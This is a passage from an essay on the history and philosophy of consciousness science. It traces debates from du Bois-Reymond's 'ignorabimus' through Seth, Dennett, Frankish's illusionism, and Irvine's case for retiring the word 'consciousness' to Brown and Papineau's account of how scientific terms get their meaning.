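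The problem of life seems solved partly because biologists took over growth, heredity and metabolism and left feeling to psychologists and philosophers. This weakens the analogy between vitalism and the hard problem more than anything in Chalmers's replies. Bichat counted the sensibility that reaches the brain among the vital properties of tissue. A physiologist today would explain how the nerve carries the signal but would not regard the feeling as a question about life.

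### "We shall not know"

Emil du Bois-Reymond, who had attacked vital force in 1848 with his iron particle, separated the question of life from that of consciousness. According to *Reconsidering the ignorabimus* (Pecere, 2020), he was an atheist who thought that physics and chemistry could in principle explain life. By 1872 he was rector of the University of Berlin and one of the best-known scientists in Germany. On 14 August that year he told a meeting of German scientists and doctors that nobody would ever explain consciousness.

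In *Ignoramus et ignorabimus*, du Bois-Reymond considered the best knowledge that science could ever reach. He argued that if we knew the position and motion of every atom in a muscle, a gland or a fertilised egg, then contraction, secretion and the growth of the embryo, all then hopelessly obscure, would become as clear to us as the movements of the planets. But if we knew as much about a brain, we would find only matter in motion, and would still not understand why certain atoms moving in a certain way should go with a feeling of pain or the smell of a rose.

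Someone with this knowledge could fully understand a dreamless sleeper, but would no longer understand the sleeper once the first faint image of a dream appeared. The materialist Carl Vogt had written that thought is to the brain as bile is to the liver. Du Bois-Reymond did not find this comparison undignified, but he objected that it suggested the mind could be understood from the brain's structure as well as bile can be understood from the structure of a gland.

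Du Bois-Reymond also used the conservation of energy, which his friend Helmholtz had used to argue against vital force. He reasoned that a mechanical cause passes entirely into its mechanical effect, so nothing is left over to produce a sensation. He still accepted that sensations exist, and thought that one could deny free will but not pleasure and pain.

Du Bois-Reymond ended his lecture with the word "Ignorabimus", Latin for "we shall not know". The MIT Press Reader's *The Greatest Unknown Intellectual of the 19th Century* describes this as devastating for people who had hoped for a secular revelation, but he protested that he had only been serving "stale beer". Pecere finds much of the later debate already present in these years. In 1873 the philosopher Friedrich Lange imagined two worlds with the same history, gestures and sounds, in one of which nobody feels anything. Leibniz had written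 long before that nothing mechanical could explain perception.

Other opponents of vital force also set the mind apart. Thomas Henry Huxley joked in 1868 that it made no more sense to credit living matter with "vitality" than to credit water with "aquosity". Yet he had written that consciousness arising from stimulated nervous tissue was as unaccountable as the genie appearing when Aladdin rubs his lamp. In the early twentieth century, many biologists who believed that organisms were machines conceded that the mind was a separate problem.

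Some of the best-informed opponents of vitalism expected a full explanation of life but none of consciousness. If the hard problem were just vitalism carried over to the mind, they should have been the least likely to feel it. They could still have been wrong. Du Bois-Reymond thought of physics as atoms moved by central forces, a picture that physicists soon abandoned, and his evidence did not justify his claim that consciousness would never be explained.

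In a 1925 book, C. D. Broad imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical ability who could work out the structure of ammonia but could not predict how it smells. This example has held up better than the book's claim about silver chloride, which quantum mechanics soon undermined. Chemists and neuroscientists can now say which receptors in the nose respond to ammonia, but nobody has shown how the archangel could use that knowledge to predict the smell.

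### Explaining experience one property at a time

In *Being You* (2021), the British neuroscientist Anil Seth recalls that biologists stopped treating life as one great mystery and explained its properties separately. He wants to treat consciousness the same way. He calls this the "real problem" of consciousness, which is to explain, predict and control the properties of experience in terms of what happens in the brain and body. He sorts these properties into how conscious a person is, what the person is conscious of, and the experience of being a self. He expects the hard problem to shrink, and perhaps dissolve, as such explanations accumulate.

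Researchers have made progress on the first of these. Silvia Casarotto, Marcello Massimini and colleagues sent a magnetic pulse into the cortex, recorded the electrical response and measured how far a computer could compress the recording. A response that is very simple or the same everywhere compresses well and gets a low score. In 2016 they reported that a cut-off of 0.31 separated conscious from unconscious states without error in 150 people who could afterwards say what they had experienced. People scored above it when dreaming and below it in dreamless sleep. Nine of 43 patients diagnosed as being in a vegetative state also scored above it, so they may have been conscious without being able to show it.

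A doctor can now tell from outside when experience has probably begun in Du Bois-Reymond's sleeper. This would not have surprised Du Bois-Reymond, who expected that scientists might learn which motions in the brain go with which experiences. He said that learning this would be a great triumph, but denied that it would make the experiences intelligible.

Seth's explanations of particular experiences come closer to that. He thinks perception is the brain's best guess about the causes of its signals. When we look at a cup, the brain predicts how the image would change if we moved, and so we see a solid thing with a back. The brain also makes predictions in order to regulate the heart and the rest of the body. These concern whether things are going well or badly rather than the shape of an object, which is why dread is unpleasant but has no back or sides. In 2013 he and his colleagues showed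 people a virtual hand that pulsed either in time or out of time with their own heartbeat. People felt more strongly that the hand was theirs when it pulsed in time.

If Seth's account of dread is right, it explains something about what dread is like. Chalmers had allowed for such explanations in 1995. He agreed that the way the visual system sorts colours might explain why orange seems closer to red than to blue. But he called the approach limited, because it takes the existence of experience for granted and explains only its structure. Seth's account has the same limit. It explains why a creature that feels its bodily predictions would feel them as good or bad, but leaves open why the creature feels them at all.

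Seth acknowledged that the analogy with life is imperfect, since anyone can observe the properties of living things but each of us has direct access only to our own experience. He thought this mainly makes the data harder to collect. McGill University's *When the History of Science Sheds Light on the Philosophy of Mind* similarly suggests that "What is consciousness?" may fade as "What is life?" did, once scientists have distinguished the components. It might, but people can lose interest in a question without having answered it. The question about life faded because it was answered: anyone who understands how a bacterium feeds, repairs itself and divides can see that it must be alive. Seth's explanations do not yet show that a brain must be conscious, and the mystery has faded only for people who never thought this needed showing.

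### What would count as progress

In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet Chalmers a case of wine that researchers would find a clear signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. Koch conceded in 2023. In 2025 a team published a test, planned together with supporters of two leading theories, in which 256 people looked at pictures for different lengths of time. According to one theory, areas at the back of the cortex should have stayed in synchrony for as long as a picture was visible. According to the other, frontal areas should have become active again when the picture disappeared. The researchers did not find the sustained synchrony, and mostly did not find the renewed frontal activity.

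The second theory developed from Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, in which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many of its systems at once. Chalmers had already said that even if such a theory succeeded in explaining why the information is available, he would still ask why available information is felt. He would count finding laws that connect physical processes with experience, as Maxwell's equations connect charges with fields, as progress. One of his candidates is that two systems with exactly the same organisation, down to a fine enough level, have the same experiences, whatever they are made of.

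Seth disputed this kind of view in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), arguing that consciousness probably depends on our nature as living organisms, including metabolism and the work cells do to maintain themselves. If so, copying the brain's organisation in silicon might not be enough to produce consciousness, and explaining life would be part of explaining consciousness, not just a model for it. Seth's proposal doesn't revive vital force, because metabolism is chemistry, but it needs evidence that metabolism contributes to experience as well as keeping the brain alive.

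Chalmers has also said that he would change his mind about the hard problem if given an argument that functions are all there is to explain, provided it didn't assume this at the start. He thinks analogies with life cannot supply one. Dennett (2018), in *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness*, wanted researchers to ask "then what happens?" of any content that reaches consciousness. They would trace its effects, including what it leads the person to remember, say or want, and eventually how it produces the conviction that there is something more. He thought that some of these convictions were illusions, and that a complete answer would explain why Chalmers's question had seemed so hard.

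## Proposals to deny consciousness or retire the word, 2012 to 2026

In 2018 Dennett advised explaining why people feel sure that something about consciousness remains unexplained. If researchers explained that conviction without mentioning felt experience, they might decide that felt experience does not exist, as chemists decided about phlogiston. Other writers want scientists to stop using the word "consciousness" because experimenters cannot agree on what it refers to, but they leave open whether people have felt experience. Irvine and Sprevak call those who deny felt experience entity eliminativists and those who would retire the word discourse eliminativists.

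### Dennett's coffee tasters

Thirty years earlier, Dennett (1988) had defended a version of the denial in *Quining Qualia*. Philosophers use "qualia" for the ways things seem to us, such as the look of a glass of milk at sunset. "To quine" comes from a joke dictionary of philosophers' names and means to deny resolutely that something real or significant exists. Dennett accepted that people are conscious and that their experiences have properties, but he denied that these properties are special in the ways philosophers had supposed. They had traditionally held that qualia are ineffable (nobody can fully describe them to someone else), intrinsic (they do not depend on relations to anything else), private (nobody can compare one person's with another's) and directly known to the person who has them.

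His best-known argument concerns two coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, whose job is to keep the flavour of Maxwell House coffee constant. Both loved the coffee when they started, and six years later neither likes it. Chase says the coffee tastes the same as ever, but that he has become a more sophisticated drinker and no longer enjoys that taste. Sanborn says his standards are the same, but that something has gone wrong with his taste buds, so the coffee no longer tastes as it used to.

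Either man could be mistaken. If Chase cannot recognise a coffee he sipped a few minutes ago, we should doubt his memory of how it tasted six years ago. Such tests can expose extreme errors, but Dennett thought they could not settle every case. Suppose surgeons cross Chase's nerves so that sugar tastes salty, and he adapts until he calls sugar sweet again and behaves exactly as before. Perhaps sugar still gives him the salty quale and his memories have changed to match, or perhaps the adjustment happens before the quale occurs and sugar gives him the old sweet one again. A physiologist who knew every step between Chase's tongue and his remarks would still have to decide at which step the qualia occur. Chase cannot tell by introspection either, so he does not know his qualia directly.

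Chase might reply that coffee he dislikes cannot taste the same as coffee he loved. Experienced beer drinkers similarly say that if beer still tasted as it did at the first sip, they would never have gone on drinking it. If so, a taste depends partly on how the drinker reacts and is not intrinsic. Dennett thought most people would not know which answer to give, because the ordinary idea of "the way it tastes" does not distinguish the taste from the reaction. He concluded that it would be better to say there are no qualia than to repair the idea.

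Dennett compared qualia with élan vital, a later name for vital force. He argued that a biologist could use "élan vital" as a name for DNA, but that this would be foolish because everyone is now so suspicious of the term. He wanted people to be just as uncomfortable talking about qualia.

### Whether he defined qualia too richly

Many philosophers replied that Dennett had refuted only an extravagant idea of qualia. Michael Tye agreed that qualia of the traditional sort don't exist, but found it very difficult to deny qualia in the broad sense of whatever features we can introspect that make an experience like something to have. Sydney Shoemaker described qualia as the features that make sense experiences resemble and differ from one another.

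Dennett had already asked what "qualitative" adds to such definitions. He gave the example that some of his visual experiences share the property of making him think about going to bed. He can notice this property by introspection, but nobody would call it a quale. He suspected that anyone who tried to exclude such cases would end up saying that qualia are ineffable, private and directly known after all.

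The philosopher Keith Frankish named three conceptions of qualia after soft drinks. Classic qualia have the traditional features. Zero qualia are physical properties of experience that lead people to judge, wrongly, that they have classic qualia. Diet qualia are supposed to be in between, felt but not mysterious. Frankish (2007), in *Qualia*, wrote that he could not understand what diet qualia were. Frankish (2012), in *Quining diet qualia*, argued that nothing felt is left once the traditional features are taken away.

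If this is correct, it undermines Chalmers's reply that felt experience, like burning, is something everybody agrees needs explaining. Frankish thinks one side wants to explain how the brain produces classic qualia, while the other wants to explain why people think it does. The precedent from biology would then be spontaneous generation, where biologists only had to explain why it seemed to happen.

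Realists have tried to establish a shared target of explanation by giving examples of consciousness instead of describing it. In *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, Eric Schwitzgebel argued that nobody can usefully define phenomenal consciousness by breaking the concept into parts, saying what it does, or offering a synonym such as "qualia", because somebody will always dispute the definition. He instead gave positive examples, such as a pain and the look of something red, and negative ones, such as the growth of your fingernails, and expected readers to see what the positive examples have in common.

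This is a sensible way to fix the subject, and people fixed the meaning of "gold" the same way. But an illusionist can accept every example and still say that what they have in common is a physical state that people misdescribe. Mandik (2016), in *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism*, doubts that either side has a clear topic. He thinks that "qualia", "phenomenal property" and "what-it's-like-ness" are technical terms that philosophers define by means of one another.

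Irvine and Sprevak tried to rebuild Dennett's argument without his description of qualia. They imagine that a surgeon operates on a sleeping woman, Lara, and when she wakes, blue things look yellow to her. Either her qualia have changed or her memories of colours have, and she cannot find out which by introspection or even from a perfect brain scan. They reason that if we cannot find out which qualia we have, we may as well drop them. They also give what looks like a decisive reply to this argument. A person who looks at green grass, grey rock and blue sky can tell at once, without remembering anything, that the three look different.

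### Frankish's illusionism

Frankish (2016) turned the denial into a research programme in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*. He begins by considering the claim that some people can move objects by thought alone. We could accept the claim and rewrite physics, accept it and look for a known force that explains it, or conclude that it is a trick and find out how the performer does it. Frankish thinks most theories of consciousness take one of the first two approaches, and he recommends the third.

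On Frankish's view, when people introspect, they detect complicated physical states of their brains and misrepresent them as simple felt qualities. He borrows a comparison from the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey. Richard Gregory built an object that, from exactly the right angle, looks like a solid triangle of a kind that cannot exist in three dimensions. Someone who saw it only from that angle would think an impossible thing was real. Humphrey suggests that introspection gives us a similarly restricted view of our own brains. Frankish replaces the hard problem with what he calls the illusion problem, which is to explain how the brain makes experience seem felt and why the illusion is so powerful.

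One of Frankish's two main arguments concerns the causes of our beliefs. If we can fully explain why people believe in flying saucers without supposing that any exist, their belief is no evidence that they do. Even many opponents of materialism accept that events in the brain are enough to explain everything people say about their feelings. If so, what people say is no evidence that they have feelings of the special kind. A modern visitor to Rorty's tribe would reason the same way about the witch-doctors, who report demons because they eat sacred mushrooms.

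His other argument is that a property is probably illusory if it resists physical explanation and can be detected from only one point of view. Resisting explanation is weak evidence of illusion by itself. Nobody could explain radioactivity in 1896, but it was real, and anyone with a photographic plate could detect it. Felt qualities resist explanation too, and only the person who has them seems able to detect them. But realists would expect that, because they say feelings are by nature open only to the person who has them. The argument therefore helps someone who already thinks feelings might be illusory, but gives others little reason to take up that idea.

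Critics of illusionism usually reply that seeming to have an experience is already having one. A straight stick can look bent in water, but on their view anyone who seems to be in pain is in pain. John Searle wrote that where consciousness is concerned "the existence of the appearance is the reality". Frankish answers that this holds only if seeming to have a greenish experience means having an experience that feels greenish. He uses "seeming" to mean that you represent yourself as having such an experience, and that representation can be false.

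This answer removes the contradiction Searle thought he had found, but Frankish still has to say what these representations are. According to Irvine and Sprevak, Katalin Balog asked how they could be about feelings. We can think of Pegasus because we have met horses and wings, but if there are no feelings, we have never met anything from which to build the idea of one. In *Illusionism's discontent*, Balog writes as a physicalist who sees no need to give up feelings. Jesse Prinz asked why these false beliefs, unlike others, should produce such a vivid effect. He thought anyone who could explain the effect might find it just as easy to be a realist.

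Frankish suggests that the concept of a feeling combines a general idea (something simple, inner and immediately known) with an ability to recognise particular brain states. He compares it with the phrase "that kind of ectoplasm", used by a gullible spectator at a séance who is pointing at something real. The comparison shows how a concept could pick out something real but misdescribe it, as his argument requires. It helps less with Prinz's question, because the spectator is looking at a real shape, and a theory of consciousness has to explain the vividness of what he sees.

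Others object that Frankish denies the data. He replies that scientists may revise any report of an observation, including reports about our own minds. To rule out error, a realist has to say that we are aware of our feelings without any causal process in between, since causal processes can go wrong. But people remember and talk about their feelings through causal processes in the brain, so even perfect awareness could not make their reports certain. Frankish (2016), in *Not Disillusioned*, adds that treating felt experience as given assumes what is in dispute. He says we need to explain the thing we call conscious experience and should leave open whether it involves real feelings or the illusion of them.

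Frankish thinks we can go on talking about our feelings in the way that someone in the audience of *King Lear* might say Lear's anguish was heart-breaking. That is a perfectly good remark about the play, even though nobody on stage was in anguish and the remark is not about the actor's gestures. But he thinks scientists might do well to avoid the term "phenomenal consciousness". He also says illusionists and realists agree that consciousness exists, as long as "consciousness" refers to whatever state people are in when they say they feel something.

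Frankish (2024) repeated the point for readers who found illusionism ethically alarming because they took it to deny whatever makes suffering matter. Their alarm is understandable. If pain matters because of how it feels, and nothing feels like anything, it is unclear why pain matters. An illusionist must say it matters for some other reason, such as what it does to a person or how desperately the person wants it to stop.

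### Irvine's case against the word

Psychologists had tried to do without consciousness before. Around 1900 some laboratories trained observers to report their own mental processes. One side reported that all thought consists of images, the other reported thoughts without any, and neither could check the other's observations. The behaviourists responded by restricting psychology to what anyone can observe. B. F. Skinner wrote in 1953 that he objected to inner states because they were not relevant to the kind of explanation he wanted, not because he thought they didn't exist.

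Modern researchers have gone back to asking people what they experience, and they also use other methods. The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine argued in her doctoral thesis, *Consciousness science*, and in a book published in 2012 that these methods conflict too badly for science to keep the word "consciousness".

An experiment that Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham published in 2006 illustrates the conflict. They briefly showed people a square or a diamond, then a second figure, called a mask, that made the shape hard to see. Participants had to say which shape it was, guessing if necessary, and then whether they had seen it or only guessed. At two different delays between the shape and the mask, participants chose the right shape equally often, but they said more often that they had seen it when the delay was longer.

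Researchers who measure consciousness by correct choices would count people as equally conscious of the shapes in both conditions, while those who rely on what people say would count them as conscious more often with the longer delay. Lau and Passingham also found more activity with the longer delay in part of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Someone who went by correct choices alone would have had no reason to connect this activity with consciousness.

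Each measure has a serious fault. What people say depends on how cautious they are. Suppose a shape appears on half of the trials, and people just say whether they saw one. Let H be the proportion of trials with a shape on which a person says "yes", and F the proportion of trials without a shape on which the person also says "yes". Psychologists calculate the person's sensitivity as

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

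where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Two people with the same eyesight might then give these results:

| | "Yes" when there was a shape | "Yes" when there was none | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold observer | 69% | 31% | 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1.0 |
| Cautious observer | 16% | 2.3% | −1.0 − (−2.0) = 1.0 |

The observers are equally good at detecting a shape, but the bold one claims to have seen it more than four times as often. A researcher who relied on their reports could not tell whether they had different experiences or only different habits of speech.

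Sensitivity corrects for caution and gives stable results, but by this measure people often count as seeing things that they insist they did not see. Suppose somebody says she is guessing on all 100 trials but chooses the right shape on 70. Pure guessing would give about 50, with a standard deviation of 5, so her score is four standard deviations above chance. Her brain has certainly taken in something about the shape, but saying that she consciously saw it means rejecting her own report of her experience, which is usually treated as final.

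Patients with brain damage can show the same conflict. Dennett quoted the case of a man who complained that everything looked black or grey. When his doctors told him to guess the colours of dull or dark objects, he was right about half the time. Another patient could not name the colours he saw, but sorted them without a mistake and was unaware that anything was wrong.

According to Irvine and Sprevak, researchers who use generous measures of consciousness tend to find it in early sensory activity, and those who use strict ones find it in later activity connected with attention. Irvine argues that there is no sound way to choose between these measures, so a researcher who picks one is stipulating what consciousness is, when the research was meant to discover it. She also argues that the mechanisms the measures identify have no more in common than any arbitrary selection of the mechanisms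 of perception and thought. She recommends that scientists name what they measure, such as forced choice, confidence or free report. They could then predict each of these and stop arguing about which one is really consciousness.

One reply is that scientists have worked with conflicting instruments before. In the eighteenth century, mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed between the fixed points of their scales, but nobody proposed abandoning the concept of temperature. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault compared thermometers of each type with others of the same type and found, without relying on a theory of heat, that air thermometers agreed best. But Regnault's method will not settle Irvine's problem, because it favours the most consistent measure, forced choice, which departs furthest from what people say about their own experience.

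A better reply to Irvine is that measures of consciousness mostly conflict at the edge of perception, where experimenters have made things hard to see. They consistently classify a person in conversation as conscious and a person in dreamless sleep as unconscious, and the brain-stimulation index that Casarotto and colleagues developed was reliable in such clear cases. Irvine's examples show that "conscious" has many borderline cases, but so does "alive", and biologists still use that word.

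The most common objection is that people's reports of feeling still need explaining. Irvine and Sprevak admit that people care about how it feels to score a goal or eat a favourite dish, and that psychology would be incomplete if it never mentioned this. They answer that psychologists can study the reports and judgements without deciding whether feelings exist, as someone who studies childhood can discuss Santa Claus. This is a fair account of how to study beliefs about consciousness, but accepting it means giving up part of Irvine's proposal, because a psychologist who wants to know why people say they are conscious will have to keep using the word, at least when describing what they say.

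Kirkeby-Hinrup et al. (2025) write that the field is still far from able to say which of its many theories is right. In the same year, a large group of researchers argued in *Nature Neuroscience* that integrated information theory, one of the main contenders, is unscientific because nobody can test its central claims. Disagreement about theory is not a reason to drop a term. Chemists with rival theories of inflammable air could all recognise the gas, but Irvine complains that researchers on consciousness have no such agreement. *The Philosophy of Science of Consciousness Science* suggests repairing the term instead of retiring it, and lists clarifying definitions among the things that philosophers can do for the field.

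### "Emotion", "concept" and "mind"

Irvine's proposal resembles those Griffiths made about "emotion" and Edouard Machery made about "concept". Psychologists use "concept" for whatever knowledge people rely on to sort things into kinds, but their experiments have uncovered at least three sorts of such knowledge. People judge a robin to be a better example of a bird than a penguin is, which suggests that they store a typical bird, or prototype. They also classify an unfamiliar animal by its resemblance to a particular one they remember, called an exemplar. And most people say that a raccoon that vets have altered to look like a skunk is still a raccoon, so they must have something like a theory of what makes an animal what it is. Machery thinks psychologists should talk about prototypes, exemplars and theories, and stop asking what a concept is.

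Joe Gough has argued against the term "mind". According to Tümkaya, he starts from the many different ways people use "mind" and "mental", and considers the harms of using them, which include confusion, stigma and hindered research. He recommends dropping the terms wherever these harms outweigh the benefits. Stigma is an unusual reason for changing scientific vocabulary, but a word that makes some illnesses seem less real than others can do harm whatever it refers to. Gough, Griffiths, Machery and Irvine would each replace one fragmented term, whereas the Churchlands hoped to see a whole way of describing people replaced.

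The four proposals differ most in what they leave behind.

| Word | Who would drop it from science | What scientists would say instead |
|---|---|---|
| emotion | Griffiths | separate names for automatic reactions, reflective states and social constructions |
| concept | Machery | prototype, exemplar, theory |
| mind | Gough | more specific terms, depending on the purpose |
| consciousness | Irvine | forced choice, confidence, free report |

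Someone who gives up the word "emotion" can still talk about fear and shame, so everything the word covered remains under other names. The same goes for "concept". But Irvine would replace "consciousness" with names for ways of measuring. If we describe a headache by its effects on forced choices, confidence and reports, it is far from obvious that we have mentioned everything the sufferer was complaining about. A follower of Dennett would say we have, while a follower of Chalmers would say we have left out the pain. So once someone asks whether Irvine's list is complete, she can no longer avoid the question of whether felt experience exists.

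### Caloric, stars and "conscious"

Brown and Papineau observe in *Illusionism and A Posteriori Physicalism; No Fact of the Matter* that illusionists and other physicalists both think everything in the world is physical. Illusionists conclude that there is no consciousness. Their opponents conclude that consciousness is something physical, and that we had to discover this, as chemists had to discover that water is H₂O. The two sides agree on the facts about what is happening in the brain of someone with a toothache, but disagree about whether to call it a conscious pain.

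Brown and Papineau trace the dispute to the way words get their meanings. Pointing at a thing cannot settle what a word names, because the thing belongs to many kinds at once (the qua problem), so the word's meaning must include some description. But if the description included everything people believed about the thing, a single false belief would leave the word naming nothing. The meaning must therefore include some but not all of these beliefs, and speakers have no reason to decide which ones. For example, it makes no difference whether having a nucleus is part of what "atom" means, since the same things count as atoms either way.

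When a belief about something turns out to be false, and it was never settled whether that belief was part of the word's meaning, people can either revise the belief or conclude that the thing doesn't exist. Early astronomers were sure that the stars were fixed in spheres that turned around the Earth. When their successors gave up the spheres, they decided that people had been wrong about the stars, though they could have said that there are no stars. Physicists were once sure that caloric was a fluid. After finding that heat is a form of motion, they concluded that there is no caloric, when they could have said that caloric is the energy of moving particles. In Brown and Papineau's view, earlier usage did not dictate either choice. "Conscious" is now in the same position. Until recently nearly everyone assumed that conscious states were not physical, so nobody had to decide whether being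 non-physical was part of what the word meant.

The history of caloric fits this account well. Lavoisier wrote in his textbook that "we are not obliged to suppose this to be a real substance", and that caloric could simply be thought of as whatever pushes the particles of matter apart. Under that definition, physicists could have kept the word after they stopped believing that heat was a fluid. In 1911 the British physicist Hugh Callendar argued that what Sadi Carnot had called caloric, in a theory of steam engines, was the quantity now called entropy. Physicists could therefore have used the word for at least two things, but they chose not to use it for either.

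Phlogiston fits Brown and Papineau's account less neatly. They include it among their examples but describe it as absorbed in combustion, whereas chemists believed that burning bodies gave it off. In the 1780s the argument over phlogiston was about facts. Kirwan expected to get fixed air from calxes that contained no carbon, which was impossible whatever words chemists used. The argument became one about the word "phlogiston" only after chemists agreed on what happens when a metal calcines. Odling and Chang have since judged the word more generously than Lavoisier did. Brown and Papineau's account fits this later stage, so it applies to consciousness only if illusionists and physicalists already agree on the facts.

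Vital force is a mixed case because its supporters meant different things by it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Eliminativist Approach to Consciousness* suggests that we could identify élan vital with the properties that define life, drop it as imprecise, or say that everything has a little of it, and that these options differ mainly in wording. That is plausible for Liebig, who thought vital force might be a property that matter acquires when its particles are arranged in a certain way. It is wrong for Driesch, who defined entelechy as having no location in space, so embryologists could not have identified it with a chemical gradient. Usage can therefore sometimes settle whether to identify a concept with something else or drop it, when someone has defined the term in advance.

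Scientists who dropped "caloric", "phlogiston" and "vital force" still had the everyday words "heat", "burning" and "life". If astronomers had dropped "star", they would have needed another word for the bright points in the sky. "Qualia" and "phenomenal property" are technical terms that philosophers have often defined in ways physicalists cannot accept. We could drop them and still talk about pain. "Pain" and "conscious" are more like "star". Frankish takes a similar position, denying that there are phenomenal properties but agreeing that there is consciousness.

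Brown and Papineau consider the objection that being non-physical must be part of the concept of consciousness, because people cannot help thinking of consciousness that way. They reply that people were also strongly inclined to think that the stars went around them. Frankish might answer that astronomy ended that belief, whereas no theory stops an experience from seeming more than physical. But a lasting illusion about something does not show that the thing is unreal. Two lines of equal length still look unequal when arrowheads at their ends point in different directions, and nobody concludes that the lines do not exist.

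Some philosophers think the meaning of "consciousness" is already settled. In *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, Tartaglia agrees with Frankish that if physicalism is true, phenomenal consciousness must be an illusion, and that no position in between is tenable. Tartaglia rejects physicalism, partly because physicalist illusionism would undermine the evidence for our picture of the physical world. Brown and Papineau would say that this treats one way of making the word precise as if it had always been the only way. They allow that there may be practical reasons to prefer one way. For example, if the people who tried women for witchcraft at Salem had learned that the accused had no magical powers, they would hardly have gone on calling them witches, whatever the word strictly required. For consciousness, Brown and Papineau think it makes more sense to accept that conscious states are physical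 than to say that there are none.

Brown and Papineau's diagnosis covers only people who already agree that everything is physical. Bishop and Stich had shown that neither side in the dispute about belief could get from a theory of reference to a conclusion about what exists, and Brown and Papineau show the same for two sides in the dispute about consciousness. Chalmers disagrees with both sides about the facts. He thinks that a complete physical copy of a person might lack something the person has. Brown and Papineau accept that this is a real question, and point out that we can ask it without using the word "conscious".
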